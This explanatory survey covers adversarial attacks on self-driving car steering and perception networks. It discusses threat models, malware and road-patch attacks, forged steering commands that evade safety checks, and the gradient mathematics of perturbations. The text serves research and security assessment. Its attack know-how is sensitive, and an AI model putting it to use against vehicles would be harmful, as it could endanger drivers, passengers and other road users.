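# Adversarial attacks on self-driving cars: steering models and perception systems

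## How learned systems steer a car, and what an evasion attack is

An adversarial attack on a self-driving car deliberately alters the car's sensor data so that its software misinterprets the road and steers, brakes or accelerates wrongly. The attacker may use a pattern on the asphalt, stickers on a sign, a beam of light aimed at a sensor, or an edit to the digital image between the camera and the computer. Such attacks are possible because most cars that steer themselves rely at some point on a neural network. This is a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which engineers set by training the network on examples. A network can be accurate on ordinary roads and still give a badly wrong output for an image that a person would find unremarkable.

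Self-driving cars use up to three main kinds of sensor. Cameras record colour and texture, so software can read signs and traffic lights, but a single image contains no direct measurement of distance. LiDAR times the return of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional outline of the surroundings. Radar does something similar with radio waves. It resolves less detail than LiDAR but measures speed, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) notes that it works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Combining these data into one estimate of the surroundings is called sensor fusion. Some manufacturers, most notably Tesla, use neither LiDAR nor radar.

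The effect of an attack also depends on who is responsible for the driving. In driver assistance (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed while a human watches the road and must be ready to take over at any moment. In driverless operation (Level 4), the car drives with nobody at the wheel, within an area and conditions that the operator has defined. An attack on a Level 2 car has to do its damage before the driver reacts. Since a Level 4 car has no driver, only the rest of the system can prevent the damage.

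### Steering straight from pixels

The simplest design is a single network that converts pixels into a steering command. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau described an early example, built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. The camera supplied a grid of 30 by 32 pixels, and a laser range finder added a coarser grid of 8 by 32. These inputs fed 29 intermediate units, which fed 45 output units, each representing one curvature between sharp left and sharp right. The vehicle followed the highest-scoring curvature. After training on 1,200 computer-drawn road images, ALVINN drove a converted Chevrolet van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second.

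The chip maker NVIDIA revived the idea in 2016 with DAVE-2, which later became a common target for attack research. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes the full layout. The software takes a frame from one camera behind the windshield, crops it to the region below the horizon, and splits it into one brightness channel and two colour channels. The first of the network's nine layers rescales the pixel values by a fixed rule. The next five are convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image (5 by 5 pixels in the first three, 3 by 3 in the last two) and record how strongly each spot matches each filter's pattern. Training alone shapes these filters to detect useful features such as the edge of the road. Three fully connected layers then reduce the result to one number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The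 team used the inverse because driving straight means an infinite radius, whereas 1/r passes smoothly through zero between a left turn and a right turn. The network has about 250,000 parameters, and the system ran at 30 frames a second.

The team trained the network on about 72 hours of human driving, with each frame paired with the driver's steering at that moment. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared difference between the network's steering output and the driver's. Good drivers seldom stray from the lane, so the team added images of the road as seen when the car is off-centre or at an angle to the lane, taken from side cameras or produced by warping. They paired each of these images with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98 percent of the time, not counting lane changes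 and turns.

In 2016, the online education company Udacity ran a public contest to predict steering angles from the centre camera of a test car and released the recordings, which let outsiders build steering models too. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues, 2019) used 33,608 of these images. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) used 33,805 for training and 5,614 for testing. Both groups attacked the contest entry Epoch and a remake of DAVE-2.

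These remakes share a name but differ greatly in size. The one by Deng and colleagues has 6.3 million parameters and the one by Chernikova and colleagues has 467 million, while NVIDIA's original has 250,000. The count comes to 467 million if every filter moves one pixel at a time. The filters in NVIDIA's first three layers move two pixels at a time, which shrinks the image quickly and leaves the later layers far less to process. A result "on DAVE-2" may therefore apply to a network very different from the one NVIDIA used on the road.

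### Lane centering

Most cars on sale use a different method, called lane centering, a driver-assistance function that detects lane lines and steers to keep the car between them. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) reports it on models from Tesla, Cadillac, Honda, Toyota and Volvo. The software first crops the camera frame to the stretch of road ahead. A network marks points along the lane lines, and a fitting routine draws a left and a right curve through them. A controller built on conventional mathematics then takes the middle between the curves as the desired path and computes the steering angle that follows it best, given the car's speed and physical limits. The steering hardware carries out the command, but limits how fast the angle can change. In the system studied in the paper, the limit was 0.25 degrees per hundredth of a second.

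In this design, the network outputs a lane line rather than a steering angle, and a controller steers the car along that line. An attacker therefore has to make the network output a bent line, which the controller then follows even though it is working correctly.

Lane centering is a small example of the modular pipeline, in which separate stages handle perception (what is around the car), prediction (what other road users will do), planning and control. Engineers can test and replace each stage separately, but Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) argue in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* that hand-written rules never cover all the rare situations in city traffic.

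### Networks that plan a path

Within a few years, NVIDIA's engineers stopped using a steering angle alone as the network's output. PilotNet, the successor to DAVE-2, outputs a trajectory, and an independent controller steers the car along it. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) explain the change in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*. The same steering angle leads to different paths depending on the car, the road surface and the sideways slope. The current angle also doesn't show where the car will be in three seconds, and it is awkward to combine with an obstacle detector. In training, the target for each frame was 100 points spaced one metre apart along the centre of the lane.

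Current research models keep this arrangement on a larger scale. An end-to-end model is a single network, or a chain of modules trained together, that maps sensor data to driving commands or a planned path. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between jointly trained modules and vision-language-action models, which are single large networks that process images and text together and output a driving action. Both produce a list of future positions, called waypoints.

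Alpamayo 2 Super, an open model from NVIDIA, is a vision-language-action model. A 32-billion-parameter part interprets frames from up to seven cameras together with the car's recent motion, and a 2-billion-parameter part turns that interpretation into a trajectory. The model can also write out a reason for the manoeuvre. NVIDIA offers it as a teacher for compact models, which developers train to imitate it and then run in the vehicle.

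### What cars and robotaxis run in late 2026

Waymo, whose robotaxis have covered more than 200 million miles without a human driver, plans paths with a large learned model and then checks them. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data over time, a second, derived from Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes from camera images, and a decoder turns the output of both into trajectories. A separate onboard layer then tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo rejects networks that go directly from raw pixels to steering commands because it considers their decisions hard to trace. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, made the same case against competitors in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). The contrast is less stark than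 the company suggests, because Waymo also trains its model end to end, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* observes.

Tesla's system is closer to the design that Waymo rejects. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026), the head of the company's AI team, describes a single network that takes in video from eight cameras, sound, navigation instructions and the car's speed. It produces two numbers, one for steering at the next time step and one for acceleration or braking. The design resembles DAVE-2 with acceleration and braking added, but its input is much larger. Elluswamy puts it at roughly two billion tokens (small units of data) for a 30-second history, while DAVE-2 worked from one frame at a time.

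It is harder to establish how much of Tesla's driving is driverless. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reported the company's figure in December 2026 but noted that it might include supervised miles. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* gives nearly 2 million unsupervised miles by the end of September. In customers' own cars, the system remains driver assistance. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* instructions require active supervision, and the company expects to lift that requirement no earlier than the second quarter of 2027, and then only inside its robotaxi zones.

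Other manufacturers plan to move in the same direction. Nebot and Berrio Perez, relying heavily on company roadmaps, describe supervised end-to-end driving as an emerging product category, with partnerships such as Mercedes-Benz with NVIDIA planning deployments from 2026. Goff, Hogan and colleagues wrote in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) that most self-driving systems still relied on hand-coded perception outputs and engineered rules. Counts of how many cars still steer by lane lines are hard to find, but cars stay on the road for many years, so the lane-centering systems of 2020 are still in use.

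Like today's systems, the small steering networks of 2016 to 2020 used a chain of learned operations. Attacks exploit the fact that a small change in the pixels can grow through this chain into a large change in the command. But the older networks had only one camera and no memory, and nothing checked their output. An experiment on a DAVE-2 remake can therefore establish that a kind of attack is possible, but it provides very little evidence about how often the attack would work on a Waymo or a Tesla.

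### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model during use so that the model gives a wrong output. The change is called a perturbation. In the usual example, someone puts a few black and white stickers on a stop sign. A human driver still reads "stop", but the network that classifies signs classifies it as a speed limit sign. A car that relied on that network alone would drive on. The stickers don't change the network's weights, so it classifies the sign correctly again once they are removed.

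Poisoning happens earlier than evasion, when the attacker tampers with the training data. For instance, the attacker might add pictures of stop signs that carry a small yellow square and are labelled "speed limit", so that the model is faulty before it is installed in any car. Bojarski and colleagues saw this happen by accident in PilotNet, where a few mislabelled stretches of video caused unexpected failures. Poisoning requires access to the developer's data, while evasion requires only access to the car's input, either from the roadside or, as Chernikova and colleagues assume, through the car's internal network.

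### When a steering error counts as a success

An attack on a stop sign succeeds if the classifier mislabels the sign. A steering angle is a continuous number, and almost any change to the image shifts it by some amount, so researchers have to decide how large a shift counts as success. Deng and colleagues set the threshold at 0.3 on a scale from -1 to 1, partly because an error of that size adds up to a considerable displacement of the car. They also show that the attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the threshold, falls as the threshold rises, so a reported rate means little unless the threshold is given too.

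Chernikova and colleagues tried two ways around the problem. One was to sort the angle into three classes, left, straight and right. This gives a clear yes or no again, but it treats a slight bend and a hard turn alike once both pass the cut-off. The other was to keep the number and measure how much its squared error grew, which can make a small change look large when the original error was tiny. One of their altered images moved the predicted angle from -4.25 to -2.25 degrees. Whether those two degrees matter depends on the speed, the width of the lane and how long the error lasts.

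Sato and colleagues instead judge an attack by how far it moves the car sideways. On a highway, an attack succeeds if it pushes the car 0.735 metres, enough to leave the lane, within 2.5 seconds, which they take as a driver's average reaction time. On a local road, 0.285 metres is enough. This criterion is a much better measure of danger, but applying it requires knowing how the car moves.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

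In an open-loop test, researchers run the model on recorded data, so the model's output doesn't affect the next frame. NVIDIA notes that if the model changes lanes, the car alongside may continue on its recorded path. In a closed-loop test, the model's output moves a real or simulated car, which changes what the camera records next.

An open-loop error can overstate or understate the danger of an attack. Sato and colleagues calculate that, under the steering cap described above, a single manipulated frame can turn the steering by at most 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrives, which at 45 miles per hour shifts the car sideways by up to 0.3 millimetres. An open-loop test could still record a very large error for that frame. To push the car out of its lane, the attack has to keep working frame after frame, while the car's own movement changes the view the attacker designed it for. But errors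 can also build on each other, because a car that has drifted is in a position that the steering model's training data may hardly cover.

Closed-loop tests can use recorded video instead of a fully artificial world. For DAVE-2, Bojarski and colleagues warped each recorded frame to show the road from wherever the network's steering would have put the car. If the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator recorded a human intervention and put the car back. Each intervention counted as six seconds of non-autonomous driving, so ten interventions in 600 seconds gave a score of 90 percent autonomy. This method works well for ordinary lane keeping but is less suited to attacks, because the warped images get worse the further the car departs from the recorded path, and attackers want large departures. A good simulator score also doesn't guarantee good driving on the road. The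 PilotNet team reported a case in which optimising for simulation results made the car drive worse on the road.

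## What attackers are assumed to know, reach and want

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on what the attacker can do, and researchers make very different assumptions about that. They state these assumptions in a threat model, which covers the attacker's access to the car, knowledge of its software, goal and practical limits.

### Access to the car's input

Chernikova and colleagues assume the attacker has taken over one of the car's electronic control units, the computers that manage functions such as the engine and the brakes. These units exchange messages over a shared network called the CAN bus. A CAN message carries no proof of who sent it, so a hijacked unit can send messages that appear to come from the camera and feed the steering model an altered image.

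CAN is far too slow for video. A classic CAN bus carries about one megabit per second, so it would take about seven seconds to send one uncompressed colour frame from the Udacity recordings, which is 640 by 480 pixels and about seven megabits. Cars instead send video over dedicated cables, and a talk at the industry conference AutoSens describes links that carry up to 12 gigabits per second. To alter the picture, an attacker would therefore have to control the camera, its cable or the computer that receives the images. Newer cars may also protect that connection. The MIPI Alliance (2024), which writes interface specifications, released a framework that October for securing camera data from end to end.

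Deng and colleagues avoid the bandwidth problem by placing the attacker inside the driving computer. In their scenario, malware arrives with an over-the-air update and changes each image just before the network receives it. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists other ways in, such as stolen credentials, flaws in a manufacturer's remote services, or a wireless device connected to the car's network. It rates malware as the strongest option because one malicious update could reach a whole fleet, while a connected device affects a single car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) assumes the break-in has already succeeded and measures the damage on model cars, so its results don't show how hard it is to get in.

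Other attackers never enter the car. Sato and colleagues imagine someone posing as a road worker who lays a printed adhesive patch on the lane late at night, when traffic is light. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), Sun, Li and colleagues display the pattern on a screen at the back of a vehicle driving ahead of the victim. In *AD²* (2026), Sahu, Hazra and colleagues simulate signals aimed at the camera itself: sound waves that disturb its image stabiliser and blur the picture, and electromagnetic interference that leaves coloured strips across the picture. These attackers don't have to defeat security software, but they control only part of what the sensor receives, and a printed pattern has to work as distance and light change.

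### Why not command the steering directly?

An attacker who has already broken into the car's computers seems to have little reason to fool a neural network. In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Tencent Keen Security Lab misled a Tesla with stickers on the road, but it also took over the Autopilot computer of a Model S and steered the car with a wireless gamepad, even when the driver had not switched Autopilot on. According to Boing Boing's *mote in cars eye* (2019), the lab had to get past several layers of protection to do this, and Tesla said it had since fixed the vulnerability.

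An attacker can send direct steering commands without controlling the driving computer. *CASAD* (2019) describes an attacker who reprograms the parking-assistance unit to send false angles to the steering unit. The CAN bus has enough bandwidth for a steering command but not for a camera image, so the hijacked control unit that Chernikova and colleagues assume is much better placed to forge the command than to alter the image.

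They give two reasons for altering the image anyway: people looking at the camera picture will not become suspicious, and anomaly-detection software will not raise an alarm. Deng and colleagues argue similarly that the driving system or the driver could detect and stop direct interference, but a driver looking at the car's display would not notice a tiny perturbation.

Making a perturbation invisible does little to hide the attack from the driver, who notices the wheel turning and the car leaving its lane whatever the cause. An invisible perturbation is harder to spot than a substituted camera image, but a forged steering command doesn't change the image at all.

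The argument about anomaly detection is better, though it depends on what the detector monitors. After an image attack, the car's own controller issues the steering command, in the right format and within its usual limits. An attacker who forges commands has to imitate all of this. Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, showed in simulation that this is possible. Their malware waits for a dangerous moment, such as when the car is within 10 centimetres of the lane's edge, and then steers towards that edge. It keeps each change below the system's safety limits and corrects the message's checksum, a number that the receiver uses to spot corrupted data. The attacks caused a hazard in 83.4 percent of cases, and 99.7 percent of those hazards came without warning.

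A detector that monitors the computer's workload would be more likely to miss an attack that changes the steering command directly than one that perturbs each frame. Nguyen and colleagues found that computing a fresh perturbation for each frame with a repeated search slowed the system markedly, while changing the steering command added almost no overhead. A universal perturbation, which the attacker computes in advance and adds to every frame, largely removes this telltale slowdown.

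In the most direct comparison, Zhou and colleagues tested two attacks on the cruise control, rather than the steering, of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from comma.ai that owners install in their own cars. In the simulator CARLA, the car approached a slower vehicle at 60 miles per hour. One attack altered the image so that the vehicle ahead seemed further away. The other sent false acceleration commands that stayed within the safety limits. An attack counted as successful if the cars collided even though a simulated driver reacted after 2.5 seconds.

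With automatic emergency braking off, the altered image and the false commands did about equally well, at 82.6 and 81.9 percent. When emergency braking was on and used the same camera, the altered image stayed at 82.6 percent because it misled the braking system too. The false commands fell to 20.3 percent because the braking system still received correct camera images. When the braking system had its own camera, the altered image dropped to 48.7 percent. The false commands don't affect any camera, so their 20.3 percent should still apply, and the altered image would keep a smaller lead.

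The reply therefore holds when a second safety function relies on the same images, or when the car protects its commands better than its camera data. Some car models encrypt their commands. For steering, the first condition is harder to meet, because emergency braking looks for obstacles ahead and doesn't check whether the car is keeping to its lane. A lane-departure warning that uses the same camera would be a closer equivalent. In a car like Waymo's, which checks each planned path before driving it, an altered image has to produce a path that passes the check, while a command forged after the check avoids it.

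For most steering systems, an intruder would probably find it easier to send steering commands directly than to alter the camera image. Experiments that alter the digital image are still useful for measuring how sensitive a network is, but they are less convincing as descriptions of what a criminal would do. This objection doesn't apply to road patches, rear displays or signals aimed at a sensor, because those attackers have no access to the steering commands.

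### Knowledge of the model

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows neither the weights nor the design. Some black-box attackers can submit images to the model and observe its outputs. Sahu and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot, and who can only apply ready-made distortions or build the attack on a substitute model and rely on transfer, meaning that the attack also works on the real model.

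Researchers use "grey-box" inconsistently for attackers whose knowledge falls between white-box and black-box. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies, gives the example of an attacker who knows the model's architecture but not its weights. The grey-box attacker of Sun and colleagues may know the weights and lacks only the car's live outputs and planned route. Most other researchers would call that attacker white-box. In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025), the grey-box attacker prepares the attack on a different model trained on the same data.

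Deng and colleagues' average success rate was about 98 percent for four of their five white-box attacks, but only 4 percent when they reused attacks on a model the attacks had not been built for. Even their black-box attacker had an advantage, because all the models were trained on the same Udacity recordings, and an outsider would not normally have a manufacturer's training data.

Researchers disagree about whether white-box knowledge is realistic. *UniAda* (2026) describes white-box attacks prepared offline as the most significant threat to deep learning systems, but also says white-box methods mainly benefit software verification. Sahu and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, consider transfer the most realistic route into commercial systems, because manufacturers keep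 their software closed and there is no effective general way to reverse-engineer it.

How easily an attacker can learn a system's internals depends on the car. White-box knowledge of OpenPilot is easy to get because anyone can download it. Zhou and colleagues put its active users at more than 10,000, across over 250 supported car models, which is a very small share of the cars with driver assistance. Sato and colleagues argue that an attacker could buy or rent a car with a closed system and reverse-engineer it, and they cite the Tencent work as proof. Tencent Keen Security Lab gained full control of Tesla's Autopilot computer before building its attacks on the wipers and lane recognition. But this was a professional laboratory that had already presented Tesla research in each of the two previous years, and Tesla said the work had taken "an extraordinary amount of time, effort, and skill",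 as quoted in InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*. Sato and colleagues tested their own attack on OpenPilot, which they did not have to reverse-engineer.

Extracting the weights from one car would give an attacker the weights of every car with the same software, though they would become less useful whenever an update replaced the network. The attacker might instead train a model to imitate the network. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists several ways to copy a model, including repeated queries and side channels such as the time a computation takes. Queries work best when the attacker can see detailed outputs, and a car's display shows much less than a research model returns.

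Model weights are even harder to obtain from robotaxis, because the operator keeps the vehicles and a passenger can't take one apart. Sun and colleagues assume that an attacker can use a car's make and model to obtain the weights. The make and model may help to identify the software, but they don't supply the weights. For a closed system, a white-box result is best treated as a worst case, which the manufacturer can test because it has the model.

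Assumptions about what attackers know also vary by sensor. Khan and colleagues found that most black-box attacks targeted cameras, while attacks on LiDAR and radar usually relied on white-box knowledge. High success rates against LiDAR and radar may therefore reflect the assumption that attackers know more about the system.

### Goals and limits

Some attackers want to disrupt the driving in any way they can, as in the tests by Sahu and colleagues, while others want a particular result. In the work of Sato and colleagues, the attacker wants to push the car out of its lane, where it may leave the road or hit another vehicle. Emergency braking might prevent the car from hitting another vehicle, but once stopped it can still be hit from behind. The attacker in Zhou and colleagues' work wants the car to stop on a clear road, which can cause a rear-end collision or a traffic jam. Wang and colleagues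 distinguish between hiding a real traffic sign, so that a car might ignore a stop sign, and making the car detect a sign that isn't there.

Sun and colleagues describe an attacker who wants the car to arrive safely, but at the wrong place. The attacker's vehicle stays in front of the victim's car and changes the pattern on its screen according to how that car responds, guiding it through one junction after another. They name a passenger in an unfamiliar city and a vehicle carrying cash among the possible victims. Diverting a car requires control over a much longer stretch of driving than causing a crash, which may need only a few seconds of error.

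The attacks are designed to avoid notice in different ways. Sato and colleagues use only shades of grey on their patch, keep it darker than the lane lines, and leave the original lines visible so that drivers see an ordinary dirty repair. The screen used by Sun and colleagues is in plain view and could pass for advertising, but they hide its effect by keeping the victim's driving smooth and lawful. At a red light, the attacker's vehicle stops and switches the pattern off so that the car behind obeys the signal.

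In a Level 2 car, an attack must also succeed before the driver reacts. Sato and colleagues allow 2.5 seconds, which is an average, so an attentive driver may react sooner and a distracted one later. Taking over is physically easy because OpenPilot gives way to less than 3 newton-metres of extra torque on the steering wheel. Slow attacks such as diversion are more plausible against a driverless car, where no driver can intervene.

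Malware that alters live images has much less time to work. Chernikova and colleagues' attack took about 5 seconds per image for one model and 25 for the other, while OpenPilot processes a new frame every 50 milliseconds. The attacker must therefore prepare a universal perturbation in advance or, as Zhou and colleagues did, keep adjusting the pattern from the previous frame.

| Access | Knowledge | Goal | Example study |
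|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked control unit forges camera data | White-box | Wrong steering direction or angle | Chernikova and colleagues |
| Malware alters images | White-box, or black-box by transfer | Large steering error | Deng and colleagues |
| Malware alters images while driving | White-box | Collision with the vehicle ahead | Zhou and colleagues (2023) |
| Malware forges driving commands | System design and safety limits | Collision, lane departure or needless stop | Zhou and colleagues (2022) |
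| Printed patch on the road | White-box | Lane departure within 2.5 seconds | Sato and colleagues |
| Stickers or posters on signs | Black-box by transfer | Hidden or invented signs | Wang and colleagues |
| Sound or electromagnetic signal aimed at a camera | Black-box without queries | Any disruption of driving | Sahu and colleagues |
| Vehicle ahead with a rear display | Grey-box with weights, or black-box by transfer | Diversion to another destination | Sun and colleagues |

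## From altered pixels to an altered path: the mathematics

Deng et al. and Chernikova et al. attacked steering networks that take in images of 128 by 128 pixels with three colour channels, so each frame is 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 numbers from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). An attacker with access to the computer can change all of these numbers at once, and many changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the steering.

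### Why small changes add up

Write x for the frame, f(x) for the steering output and d for the perturbation, which is a list of 49,152 changes. When the changes are small, a linear estimate predicts the new output:

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + g·d

Here g is the gradient, a list of 49,152 numbers that give the rise in the output per unit rise in each input. The dot product g·d is the sum of all the input changes, each multiplied by its own gradient value.

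Researchers keep perturbations hard to see by limiting their size, which they measure with a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single input value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it measures overall size. Under an L-infinity limit e, the attacker shifts the output most by raising every input value that has a positive gradient by e and lowering every one that has a negative gradient by e. Each product in g·d is then positive, so the output shifts by e times the sum of the absolute values in g.

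Suppose the steering output runs from -1 to 1 and the average |g| is 0.001, so that taking one input from black to full brightness moves the output by a thousandth. Let e be 2/255, which is two steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale and too small a change for a person to notice. The shift is then 49,152 × 0.001 × 2/255, or about 0.39, almost a fifth of the distance from full left to full right. A bright line that raised 1,000 inputs with average gradients by 0.4 each would move the output by at most about 0.4.

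Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 2/255, most of the effects cancel. The typical total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, so it is 0.001 × 2/255 × √49,152, or about 0.0017. If all the gradient values have the same size, the attack is about 222 (√49,152) times as strong as the noise.

*Adversarial Driving* (Wu et al., 2021) measured this gap on a steering network with a larger input of 160 by 320 pixels. Over 800 attacks at the same strength, perturbations computed for each image moved the steering by 0.478 on average, again on a scale from -1 to 1, while random noise moved it by 0.002, a ratio of about 240. Equal gradients would predict a wider gap, since the square root of the network's 153,600 inputs is 392. Real gradients are uneven, and random effects cancel less completely when a few inputs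 matter much more than the rest. If the paper's strength setting of 1 means one brightness step out of 255, the result implies an average |g| of about 0.0008, close to the value assumed above.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed the linear explanation for image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They argued that an attack's effect can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, because each input adds a term to the sum while the limit on each pixel's change stays the same. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues corrected this rate in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). Engineers usually start training with weights whose typical size is inversely proportional to the square root of a unit's number of inputs. An image with twice the width and height therefore has four times as many inputs but half the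 gradient at each, so the attack's effect doubles instead of quadrupling, while the effect of random noise stays the same.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this square-root growth for untrained networks and found in experiments that it persisted after ordinary training. Strongly penalizing large gradients during training weakened the effect. They also found that the last few points of accuracy came with much steeper gradients, and that gradients were steeper on images outside the training set. Their networks were classifiers, but if steering networks behave the same way, they will be most sensitive on unfamiliar roads.

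*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews alternatives to the linear explanation. The earliest is that adversarial images lie in pockets of the input space that a network almost never encounters. Another is that networks learn features that predict the right answer but that a small perturbation can reverse. Under the linear explanation, attacks transfer between networks because networks trained on the same task learn similar linear functions and so have similar gradients.

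That can still be consistent with the 4 percent success rate that Deng and colleagues found when they reused attacks on other models. Suppose the gradients of two networks agree in sign for 60 percent of the inputs. In the worked example, 60 percent of the effects then push the second network the intended way and 40 percent push it back, which leaves a fifth of the original shift, or about 0.08. This is more than 40 times the effect of random noise but well below the 0.3 that Deng and colleagues required, so a low success rate at that threshold doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

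### What the attacker optimises

An attacker can also fix the desired shift and look for the smallest perturbation that produces it. Under the linear estimate, the change needed per input is the shift divided by the sum of |g|. In the worked example, a shift of 0.3 needs a change of 0.0061 per input, about one and a half brightness steps. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) derives a similar formula for a linear classifier, where the required change is small if the image's score is small compared with the classifier's weights.

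Real networks are not linear, so the gradient changes as the image changes. Most attacks therefore search for a perturbation in small steps, guided by an objective, a formula whose value the search tries to make as low as possible. The objective of Chernikova and colleagues for steering angles is:

minimise ‖d‖₂ − c × (f(x + d) − y)²

The first term is the L2 size of the perturbation, which the attacker wants to keep small. In the second, y is the correct steering angle from the recording, so the bracket is the steering error. Its square is subtracted because the attacker wants a large error. The constant c sets how much extra perturbation the attacker will accept for a given error. Chernikova and colleagues settled on 100. The recordings store angles divided by 25, so an error of 2.5 degrees counts as 0.1. That gives 100 × 0.1² = 1, which offsets a perturbation of L2 size 1. Spread evenly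 over 49,152 inputs, a perturbation of that size changes each by just over one brightness step.

This objective does not let the attacker choose the direction of the steering error. If the network already steers slightly too far left, the quickest way to increase the squared error is to push it further left. If its output is exactly right, the gradient of the squared error is zero and gives the search no direction. The balance between the two terms is also unstable. For a truly linear network, the penalty on a perturbation would grow in proportion to its size, while the squared error would eventually grow with the square of its size. The search would then either stay near zero or continue until the pixels reached black or full brightness. It stops in between only if the network is not linear or the search runs out of steps.

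Deng and colleagues avoid both problems by giving the search a target:

minimise ‖d‖₂ + J(f(x + d), f(x) + Δ)

J measures the gap between the altered output and the target, which is the original output plus a chosen shift Δ. The sign of Δ determines which way the steering moves. Once the output reaches the target, a larger perturbation increases the penalty on its size without reducing J. The formula doesn't use the correct angle y, so an attacker can apply it to live images that have no recorded angle. Deng and colleagues set Δ to 0.3, kept every pixel between 0 and 1, and limited the search to 100 steps.

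The gradient-sign attack is faster. It applies the rule from the linear estimate directly, moving every input by a fixed amount in the direction of its gradient's sign. The iterated version takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each, because the original image's gradient becomes less accurate as the image changes. Deng and colleagues ran the iterated version with five steps and a size setting of 0.01, and it was the only one of their five attacks that failed more often than it succeeded.

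A single gradient-sign step needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network, so Wu and colleagues could run their attacks in real time on an ordinary processor. The long delay per image that Chernikova and colleagues reported comes from their slower search. An attacker can avoid this delay by accepting a cruder perturbation.

An attacker can do most of the computation in advance by training a second network, the generator G, to turn an ordinary frame into an altered one. In the version by Deng and colleagues, one part of the training objective rewards G when the steering output on its altered frame is close to f(x) + Δ. The other part rewards G for fooling a third network, the discriminator, which learns to tell altered frames from real ones. After training, G alters each new frame in one pass and needs no further access to the steering model's gradients.

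However, an image can look realistic to the discriminator even if the perturbation isn't tiny. Deng and colleagues let the generator change each pixel by up to 0.3, which is about 76 brightness steps and 38 times the limit in the worked example. The success rates for the generator and the gradient-sign attack therefore come from attacks of different sizes.

### One perturbation for every frame

A universal perturbation has to work on images that the attacker has not seen. *UniAda* defines it for steering models as a single d, within a size limit, that shifts the output by more than a chosen threshold on most images from a given set. In that paper, the set is the frames of one driving scene, such as a car stopping for a pedestrian. This is much easier than finding a d that works on every road the car might drive on.

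There are several ways to compute a single perturbation that works on many images. Deng and colleagues start with a perturbation for one image, then go through the data set and add the smallest correction that makes it work on each further image. They also train a generator to output one fixed pattern instead of a new one for each frame. UniAda adds up the objectives for all frames in the scene and lowers the total step by step. Its objective covers both steering and acceleration, and it keeps adjusting their weights so that neither dominates the search.

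The linear estimate shows why universal perturbations are weaker than image-specific ones. When the lane line moves between frames, the gradient at a given pixel may change from positive to negative. A fixed perturbation can exploit only the average of the gradients over the frames, in which opposite signs cancel. At the same strength, Wu and colleagues' image-specific attack shifted the steering by 0.478, and their universal perturbation shifted it by 0.111.

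Making the universal perturbation stronger soon stopped increasing its effect by much. As its strength rose from 0.1 to 1, the average shift tripled from 0.037 to 0.111, whereas a linear network would have shown a tenfold rise. At strengths from 2 to 8, the shift stayed between 0.113 and 0.129. Wu and colleagues explain that a stronger perturbation increases the output for some images and decreases it for others. The linear estimate is therefore useful for explaining why small perturbations work, but unreliable for predicting the effect of large ones.

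Sato and colleagues found that gradients generally can't pass through the controller that computes the steering, so attacks on lane centering need a different kind of objective. For their road patch, they maximised the slope of the desired path between the detected lines, summed over points along the path and over successive frames. The controller follows that path, so the attacker doesn't have to calculate the steering angle while optimising the patch.

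### From a wrong angle to a wrong path

How far an attack moves the car depends on the rest of the system. *End-to-End Analysis of Adversarial Attacks*, a work-in-progress paper on road patches, argues that researchers should follow an attack through planning and control, since the car's actions determine whether it is safe. For steering, a short calculation captures much of the effect.

The kinematic bicycle model, which Sato and colleagues also use, replaces the two front wheels by one wheel in the middle of the front axle, and does the same at the rear. If the front wheel points θ radians away from straight ahead and the axles are L metres apart, the car follows a circle with a radius of about L/θ. Its lateral acceleration, meaning its acceleration sideways, is the square of its speed divided by that radius:

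lateral acceleration = v² × θ / L

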